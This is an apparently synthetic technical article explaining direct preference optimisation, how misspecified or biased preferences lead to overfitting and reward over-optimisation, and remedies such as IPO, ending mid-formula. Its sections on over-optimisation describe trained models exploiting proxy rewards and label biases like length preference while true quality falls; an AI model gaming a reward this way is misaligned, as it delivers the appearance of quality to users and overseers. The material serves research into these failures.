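# Overfitting and over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation when the preferences are misspecified

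## How DPO works and what can be wrong with its preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person (or another model acting as judge) preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both steps with an ordinary supervised loss over a fixed set of pairs.

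Preferences are misspecified when DPO's assumptions or its data do not match the truth. The training loss can then fall steadily while the model's responses get worse. The derivation of DPO shows why this can happen and why DPO is rather prone to it.

### From a preference pair to a loss

Call the preferred response in a pair the chosen response, y⁺, and the other the rejected response, y⁻. DPO needs some account of how such verdicts come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt has a hidden numerical reward r(y), and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

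P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO depends on this property to be workable.

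The next ingredient is the goal that DPO shares with RLHF. Regard the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and write π₀ for the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the starting point of training. For each prompt the aim is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy drifts. A policy that always gives one answer, to which the reference model assigned a probability of 1 per cent, lies log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away. The setting β is the price of drift: a larger β is meant to keep the policy nearer to the reference model.

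This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β. Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

π★(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes these numbers sum to one, so they form a distribution. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π★) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π★. This is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

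As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(y) = β · log(π★(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The awkward term β log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores any such constant. When one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, Z cancels. What is left in place of a reward is β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the implicit reward, which anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities. Let the margin m be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response:

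m = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded preference is σ(βm), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs. Minimising this loss fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, with the language model itself serving as the reward model. The loss depends only on m, the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely.

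The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

−β · σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)].

Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so it moves in the direction of the bracketed term, making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front, βσ(−βm), sets the pair's weight in the update. σ(−βm) is the probability that the model, treated as a Bradley–Terry reward model, assigns to the opposite of the recorded preference. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight β/2, which is 0.05 when β = 0.1. With the same β, the weight falls to about 0.012 if the margin reaches 20 nats and rises to about 0.088 if it reaches −20. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the factor out could cause the model to degenerate.

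The factor that weights each pair in DPO's gradient has two properties that matter when the preferences are wrong. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so every pair keeps pushing its margin higher, and for some data β does not bound the solution. It is also largest where the model and the label disagree most, which concentrates training on the model's mistakes if the label is right. But if the model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label produces a larger gradient than the correct label would.

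### How a small error in the reward becomes a large one in the policy

The closed-form solution also shows why a modest error in the preferences can do so much damage. Suppose the data overstate one response's reward by 0.5 and get every other response right. The optimal policy then multiplies that response's odds by exp(0.5/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.1 and about 2.7 at β = 0.5. A response that should appear in 1% of samples would instead appear in about 60% at β = 0.1 and in just under 3% at β = 0.5.

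An error of 0.5 is modest. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it is the difference between an even split and a response that annotators prefer 62 times in 100, which a slight shared taste for bullet points could produce. A β of 0.1 is not extreme either, as Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their experiments on film reviews. The same error multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.05 and by 1.1 at β = 5.

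To predict a verdict with 90 per cent confidence, the model needs a βm of about 2.2. At β = 0.1 this means a margin of 22 nats, which multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by roughly 3.5 billion. At β = 0.5 the odds are multiplied by 81. The change at β = 0.1 is less extreme than it looks, because a response is made of many tokens (the word-fragments that a model produces one at a time), and 22 nats spread over a fifty-token summary is less than half a nat per token. Still, with a low β, the model has to make very large changes to the relative odds of whole responses to fit ordinary verdicts this confidently.

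These figures describe the optimum, and a finite training run may stop well short of it. But DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks an accidental protection that the two-stage procedure it replaced had. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a separate reward model usually underfits one-sided comparisons, because the ideal reward difference for a unanimous verdict is infinite and a regularised reward model never reaches it. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference model.

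There is evidence that DPO optimises reward efficiently. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue reviews with positive sentiment, and compared 22 training runs by the reward they achieved at each KL divergence. DPO achieved more reward for a given divergence than PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF), even when PPO had access to the true reward. However, the same sentiment classifier generated the preference labels and served as the true reward, so there was no mismatch between the two for DPO to exploit. This efficiency is an advantage when the preferences are right, but when they are wrong, DPO optimises for the errors just as efficiently.

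### Where the mismatch can lie

Preference labels can fail to reflect the goal because annotators hurry, misread, or favour something that merely accompanies quality. The original DPO paper contains a small example, from evaluation rather than training. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries and found that, with a simple prompt, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When DPO's summaries were compared with PPO's, human raters preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred them only 47 per cent of the time, which reversed the result. With a second prompt, which also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54 per cent of the time. If GPT-4 with the simple prompt had supplied the training labels, DPO would have optimised for length and repetition. Human labels are not a fixed standard either,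 since the human raters in the same comparison agreed with one another on only 65 per cent of judgements.

The preference model can also be misspecified even when every label records what the annotator actually prefers. The Bradley–Terry model places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, but the preferences of a group of annotators may not fit on one. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank summaries A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards reproduces this pattern. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three summaries the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair.

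Milder disagreement between annotators also causes problems. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that standard DPO treats all annotators as having the same preferences, which tends to skew the model towards the majority. The preference model can also have the wrong form for each individual. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the common assumption that people comparing two stretches of an agent's behaviour prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. A model based on regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, described human preferences better. The study used reinforcement-learning tasks rather than text, so it shows that a customary preference model can be wrong, but not which model suits written answers.

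The last mismatch comes from the language model itself. The derivation above assumed that π could take any value for every response, which is called a tabular policy. Under that assumption, Rafailov and colleagues proved that their formula loses no generality, because each reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can tell apart has a policy that expresses it. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, and changing its weights to favour one response changes the probabilities of others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward lies outside the set that the policy can express, DPO settles on the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. The resulting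 policy can be worse than the reference model. This happens in the paper's counterexample even with unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a reference model that gives every response equal probability, so better annotation would not help in that case.

A larger sample from the same annotators removes none of these mismatches, although it does average out their chance errors.

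Poor coverage is a separate problem. Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that a trained policy might produce. Even if the labels were perfect and the Bradley–Terry model true, the data could contain nothing about a type of response that the policy later favours. The DPO loss includes only responses that appear in some pair, so its effect on all other responses depends on how the model generalises. In the standard version of DPO, the reference model generates the responses in each pair, so the data at least reflect the policy's starting point. In practice, the responses may come from another model. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that an earlier team had gathered on the output of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they did not know which model had written the responses.

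In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate explicit reward models become outside the preference data. They collected the responses that a language model produced during reinforcement learning and sorted them by whether the preference data supported every token in its context. They then compared each response with one from the initial model, using a stronger reward model to determine which was better. The reward model under test agreed with the stronger one on 75.91 per cent of comparisons for supported responses and 58.10 per cent for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses rose as training went on. DPO has no separate reward model, but this does little to protect it from such errors. Its implicit reward is a function of the policy's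 own probabilities, so an error about an unfamiliar response is already an error in how often the model produces it.

Thin coverage also makes each kind of misspecification worse. If only one pair covers a type of response, there are no labels from other annotators to outweigh a wrong one. If annotators disagree, a single comparison records one person's view as if everyone shared it. If the policy cannot express the true reward, training fits the preferences that happen to have many comparisons at the expense of the others.

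### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training pairs that do not hold for new pairs. Azar and colleagues give a simple example in which 80 per cent of people prefer one response to another, but the data contain only a few comparisons of the two, and the preferred response happens to win them all. With three comparisons, this happens about half the time. A model that then treats the preference as certain has overfitted, and more comparisons would correct the error.

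Over-optimisation occurs when further optimising the training objective lowers the true quality of the model's responses. A consistent bias in the preferences can cause it, even without chance errors in the data. Held-out pairs can expose overfitting, but not a bias they share with the training data. For example, if annotators consistently favour long answers, new pairs from the same annotators will favour them too, so the loss on held-out pairs can improve along with the training loss while the answers get worse.

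The idea of over-optimisation comes from work with explicit reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial model grew, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. A KL penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping training early.

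A recent successor asks how far the amount of preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence. In their model, where the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

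s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Drift is worth having only up to roughly log(pM) nats. Beyond that the data cannot support any further gain, and the optimiser risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent.

In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve in √(log M) closely fitted the best achievable gold reward (R² of 0.97 or more with noiseless labels). The slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve, since a curve in log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train policies. One of their two methods multiplied each response's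 probability by an exponential of the proxy reward, which is the form of DPO's closed-form solution. The results are therefore closely relevant to DPO, but only indirectly, because a trained network may not reach that solution.

Researchers disagree about whether to call DPO's own decline over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they noticed a slight drop in performance late in one training run and asked whether it was over-optimisation. A year later, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concluded that over-optimisation does occur in DPO, after measuring a rise and fall in win rate much like the one in RLHF. But they also use the term "over-fitting", which they treat as the form "over-optimization" takes in supervised learning.

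Azar and colleagues call DPO's failure overfitting. They attribute it to rewards that grow without limit when the recorded preferences are unanimous, and propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), that sets a finite target for the margin. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also presents IPO as a remedy for overfitting, but *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents it as a remedy for over-optimisation, while giving essentially the same explanation as Azar, that an unbounded implicit reward overwhelms the KL term.

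In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that over-optimisation is different in kind from overfitting. They see over-optimisation as a causal or counterfactual problem: the data do not cover all the alternatives, so the policy cannot learn what would happen if it answered differently. They cite evidence that collecting fresh feedback during training reduces the problem. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because fresh feedback usually means more feedback, and more data would also reduce ordinary overfitting. The comparison supports their distinction only if the number of labels stays fixed. Despite this distinction, they write in the abstract that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent "overfitting".

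Part of the disagreement is surely about terminology, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the problem comes from chance patterns in the sample, more pairs of the same kind should help. If the labels share a bias, different labels are needed, and if coverage has gaps, the data needs comparisons among responses that the trained model actually produces. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the decline often began before training had gone through the data once, which is evidence against the simplest overfitting explanation, that the model memorises pairs by seeing them repeatedly.

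## Preferences that do not fit the assumed preference model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a nonzero chance of beating any other, so it can approximate but not exactly represent a response that always wins. Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on this case.

### When one response always wins

Suppose every annotator prefers the first of two responses. DPO's loss on the pair, −log σ(βm), then falls as the margin m grows and approaches zero only as m goes to infinity. Since the chosen response's probability cannot exceed 1, an infinite margin means that the rejected response's probability is zero. This optimum is the same for every value of β, even a large one, which is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

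Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO converts preferences into rewards. They write down a general objective, ΨPO, in which the policy should maximise

E[Ψ(p(y, y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is sampled from the policy, y′ is sampled from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses in the data, and p(y, y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′. The parameter τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both use the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Log-odds rise without limit as q approaches 1, and raising a win probability from 99 to 99.33 per cent increases them by about as much as raising it from 50 to 60 per cent. A policy that always gives one answer has a finite KL divergence from the reference model, so an infinite reward outweighs the penalty at any τ.

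Unanimity sounds rare, but a dataset with one label per pair is unanimous about every pair in it. Take a pair for which 70 per cent of people would choose the first response. If many annotators label it, the average loss is

−0.7 · log σ(βm) − 0.3 · log σ(−βm),

which is lowest at βm = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, a margin of about 8.5 nats at β = 0.1. If only one annotator labels it, one of the two terms disappears and the other has no minimum. The optimal margin is then infinite, and three times in ten it is infinite in the wrong direction.

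This applies in full only to a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately. A language model uses the same weights for similar pairs, so contradictory labels on them push those weights in opposite directions, and the model may recover something like the 70 per cent. Training also ends after finitely many steps, which keeps the margin finite in practice. However, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that even with finite training the drift from the reference model peaked at an intermediate β.

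A separate reward model gives some protection here, because it tends to underfit one-sided comparisons. Suppose it learns a reward difference of only 2 between two responses. The policy stage then multiplies their relative odds by exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 5, so β again controls how far the policy drifts from the reference. The protection depends on the choice of β, since at β = 0.1 the same reward difference multiplies the odds by about 485 million. It also depends on the reward model not being fully optimised. Azar and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, exact DPO and exact RLHF produce the same policy, even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

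### A loss with a finite target

IPO, the remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, takes its name from making Ψ the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response becomes g(y), its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. By the same algebra as for DPO, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(g(y)/τ), and its margin between any two responses is

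m(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

This cannot exceed 1/τ. Minimising the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation would give the policy, but g is unknown.

Annotators' verdicts can replace g(y) − g(y′) in the loss. The quantity to minimise is then the average of (m − I/τ)², where I is 1 if the annotator prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. The target differs for any single pair, but averaged over all pairs the two losses differ only by a constant. Writing m as u(y) − u(y′), where u(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and expanding both squares shows that the policy affects only the average of m², which both losses share, and a cross-term. The cross-term is E[m · I] with the verdicts and E[m · (g(y) − g(y′))] without them. Because y and y′ are independent draws from μ, and g averages ½ over μ, both cross-terms equal E[u(y) · (2g(y) − 1)].

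Each recorded comparison then counts twice, once in each order: with margin m and I = 1, and with margin −m and I = 0. The average of the two terms is

½[(m − 1/τ)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term does not depend on the policy, which leaves the IPO loss, (m − 1/(2τ))².

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 148. If the margin exceeds the target, the loss rises and training reduces the margin. At a margin of 5 nats, DPO with β = 0.1 would give the label a probability of only 62 per cent and would keep increasing the margin.

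The target margin for a given setting depends on how the loss is written. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as (βm − ½)², where β is another name for τ. The loss also appears as (βm − 1)², often with h for the margin. This second form has a target of 1/β and is the same loss with β = 2τ, up to a constant factor. A setting of 0.1 therefore gives a target of 5 nats in the first form and 10 in the second.

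IPO limits the effect of apparent certainty, but it treats a single label the same as a unanimous preference. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the first response, the average IPO loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 2 nats when τ = 0.1. If only one annotator labels the pair, the loss is lowest at 5 nats in favour of whichever response that annotator chose. This is still an error, but a much smaller one than the infinite margin that minimises the DPO loss on a single label.

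*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's target controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far either has moved from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives that response the higher probability. At τ = 0.1 this threshold is five nats, and the log-probabilities of whole responses can differ by far more than that simply because one response is longer.

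### The bandit tests

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems with a single prompt, a few possible responses, and a table of probabilities in place of a language model. For two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, they solved for the optimum directly. DPO gives the preferred response all the probability at every τ. IPO gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.1, 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 51 per cent at τ = 10.

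They then trained policies over three responses for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. In the first dataset A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO put all the probability on A at every τ they tried, while IPO kept the policy mixed when regularisation was strong. At the IPO optimum for these data, calculated from a uniform start, A receives about 45 per cent of the probability at τ = 1 and 96 per cent at τ = 0.1.

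A second test was meant to show that DPO eliminates a response that never wins. Such responses are common when there are many responses and few comparisons. The paper reports that DPO drove the probability of one such response, C, to zero and IPO did not. However, the listed dataset contains only two contradictory comparisons of A with B, and none involving C. DPO's loss on those data does not depend on C's logit (the parameter that sets its probability), so training on them could not have produced the reported result. The listing may be a misprint, since the claim is sound for a response that appears in the data and always loses.

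The last test used four responses with known win probabilities. The first three formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second 99 per cent of the time. The fourth beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the weight log-odds give to the 99 per cent win rate. All of these tests are toy problems, and only later experiments showed how IPO performs on language models.

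### One policy for annotators who disagree

More labels per pair would correct the false certainty, but when annotators really disagree, a single policy still has to settle how often to give each response. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability. The fitted reward difference is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a log-probability margin of about 2 nats, so A makes up about 88 per cent of the output. At β = 1 the policy would match the annotators' split of 55 to 45. IPO at τ = 0.1 exaggerates the majority preference less than DPO at β = 0.1, giving A 62 per cent.

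The labels record which response won but not how strongly the annotator preferred it. Suppose four-fifths of annotators slightly favour A, with a reward difference of 0.8, while the rest strongly favour B, with a difference of 10. The first group picks A 69 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 55 per cent of comparisons. The DPO-trained model then produces A nearly nine-tenths of the time, even though B's average reward is higher by 1.36. If the minority's difference were 100, the labels would hardly change.

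*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) relates what DPO maximises to the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's normalised Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the data. With enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count does, because at the minimum of the loss each response's predicted average win rate equals its recorded one, and a higher fitted reward means a higher predicted rate.

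The result that Azar and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with the four-response bandit. If the data compare every pair equally often, the first response wins 50 per cent of its comparisons on average and the fourth wins 69 per cent, so fully trained DPO should favour the fourth. The reported result must therefore come from uneven sampling, chance in the sample, or training that stopped short of the optimum.

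A Borda count depends on how often each alternative appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even though no annotator's preferences change. Neither more data nor full coverage would prevent this. IPO has the same weakness because its reward g is also a Borda count. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of the sampling distribution, the preferences and the reference model.

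To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer. Varying how often each answer served as the alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, shifting 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough. These are calculations from survey answers and involve no DPO training.

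In another experiment, they fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3-8B, on HH-RLHF, a public set of paired chatbot responses. They first relabelled the pairs using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. When a randomly chosen type labelled each pair, DPO's implicit reward agreed with the three types' average reward on 67.4 per cent of test pairs.

To fix this, they trained only on comparisons where all annotators agreed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one annotator prefers y to y′ are the exponential of that annotator's reward difference. The odds that all of them choose y, as against all choosing y′, are the product of these individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the reward differences, which gives their average. Training with a loss based on this raised agreement to 71.7 per cent.

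The improvement is modest. An explicit reward model trained on the original mixed labels already agreed with the average reward on 89.6 per cent of pairs, so most of DPO's shortfall in this test had some cause other than pooling. The remedy would also waste data in practice. The simulation sampled verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed, but with real annotators most disagreements would have to be discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the pairs on which the types disagree.

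Another correction requires less information, only pairs of labels known to come from the same person. Without knowing whether any labels share an annotator, it is impossible to learn the average reward, however many labels there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Variants of DPO that infer these types during training therefore need more than ordinary preference pairs.

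### Cycles and other patterns that no reward fits

Pooled preferences can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when they put responses in a consistent order. If 70 per cent prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the model requires 84 per cent to prefer A to C. If the true figure is also 70 per cent, and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting model predicts 64 per cent for A over B, 64 per cent for B over C and 76 per cent for A over C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses (A against B, B against C, C against A). Reward differences always sum to zero around a triangle, so preferences fit the model if and only if their log-odds also sum to zero around every triangle. They prove that a larger network can remove the error due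 to limited capacity, but not the error due to triangles whose log-odds do not sum to zero.

A cycle is the extreme case. In the earlier example, each of the three summaries beats the next two-thirds of the time. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) calculate in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the log-odds around this cycle sum to 3 log 2. If every pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three summaries the same reward, so DPO's optimum is the unchanged reference model.

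This neutrality depends on the data comparing every pair equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training weights each pair by how often the data compare it, even when the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the data compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, with every win rate still two-thirds. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference model, DPO's optimum is then about 75 per cent A, 20 per cent C and 5 per cent B, although the annotators' preferences give no reason to favour A.

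Pukdee and colleagues also show that the assumed preference model always fits when the chosen and rejected responses come from independent sources, such as a strong generator and a weak one. The fitted reward is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two generators assign to a response. A good fit to such a dataset therefore results from how the dataset was built and is not evidence about human preferences.

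When three annotators each rank three responses at random, a cycle occurs only 5.6 per cent of the time. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with at least three annotators and a standard random model of their rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Since a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, some cycle is almost inevitable under this model of rankings. Any given three responses are still unlikely to form a cycle, and the proof does not estimate how much cycles harm DPO.

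Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring the harm. They fitted both explicit rewards and DPO's implicit rewards to synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, using representations of increasing detail. More detailed representations lost less information about the items but exposed more inconsistent comparisons, and the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, if each finer representation keeps every distinction in the coarser one, a reward can ignore the additional detail, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any rise in that case comes from how the reward was fitted, not from a limit of DPO itself.

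Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that drops the single reward scale. Two policies play a game in which each scores by producing responses that annotators prefer to the other's. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a maximal lottery spreads probability over the responses in a cycle and chooses a single response only if that response beats all the others. In the three-way cycle above, it gives each response a probability of one third, regardless of how often the data include each comparison.

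*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. The ratio depends on how sharply annotators' choices follow their utilities, which the paper calls β (unrelated to DPO's β). For Nash learning, the ratio is about half this sharpness, and no method can guarantee a lower one if each annotator supplies one comparison. For DPO and RLHF without a KL limit, the ratio is at least about twice as large as for Nash learning. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with sharpness, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. These proofs concern the worst-case population of annotators, so they do not predict how much DPO loses on an ordinary one.

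## Win rate against drift from the reference model: the summarisation experiments

The bandit tests had one prompt and at most four responses. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues compared the same losses on language models that summarise Reddit posts. They plotted how often each trained model's summaries beat those in the dataset against how far the model had drifted from its reference model.

The experiments used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was first fine-tuned on the TL;DR dataset to summarise posts, and a frozen copy then served as the reference model. Preference training used 92,000 pairs of summaries. Three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β at each model size gave 63 combinations. Each run went through the pairs once in batches of 128, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 Turbo judged summaries of 256 held-out posts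 at four checkpoints during training and again at the end, with the summaries in random order within each comparison.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

Models that had drifted moderately from the reference model won more often than models that had hardly moved, but the models that had drifted furthest did worse again. The same rise and fall appeared with all three losses and within single runs. When β allowed a lot of drift, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the pairs and then fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

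These models did best after training on a quarter of the pairs, or about 180 updates. The learning rate rose over the first 150 updates, so they did best almost as soon as it reached its full value. Every run had the same peak learning rate, so the experiment cannot show whether slower training would have produced a higher win rate or only the same one later.

A win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be noise. The evidence that win rate rises and then falls with drift is that the pattern recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β. Rafailov and colleagues also found it when they trained Gemma-2-2B on the HH-RLHF dialogue data with DPO and SLiC. Penalising length did not remove the pattern, and the training loss did not reliably predict when it would occur.

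Model size made a large difference. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the others, reached a much lower win rate and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation. One would expect this if a small model can fit the pairs only by also changing its behaviour on many other responses, but the sweep does not isolate that cause.

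### DPO, IPO and SLiC on language models

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm). At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair reaches zero at a margin of 10 nats and stays there for larger margins. The sweep used IPO in the form (βm − 1)², which also reaches zero at 10 nats but rises again at larger margins.

SLiC has a finite target, as IPO does, but it behaved much like DPO, so the lack of such a target can't be DPO's only problem. IPO drifted less than either at a given β and was less prone to over-optimisation. A likely reason is that pairs share the model's weights, so training on one pair can push another past its target, and only IPO corrects the overshoot.

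The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate, perhaps partly because it did not drift far enough from the reference model. β means something different in each loss, so a lower KL divergence at the same β is weaker evidence for IPO than a higher win rate at the same KL divergence would be.

Resistance to over-optimisation also does not guarantee a better final model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier team's results for all three losses on larger chat models. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. On this measure, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 40.3 per cent with DPO, 35.6 with IPO and 26.9 with SLiC. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored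 26.8, 20.3 and 24.1 respectively. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, IPO scored 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than DPO on a ten-point scale.

### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues had described the rise and fall of gold reward under reinforcement learning with the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

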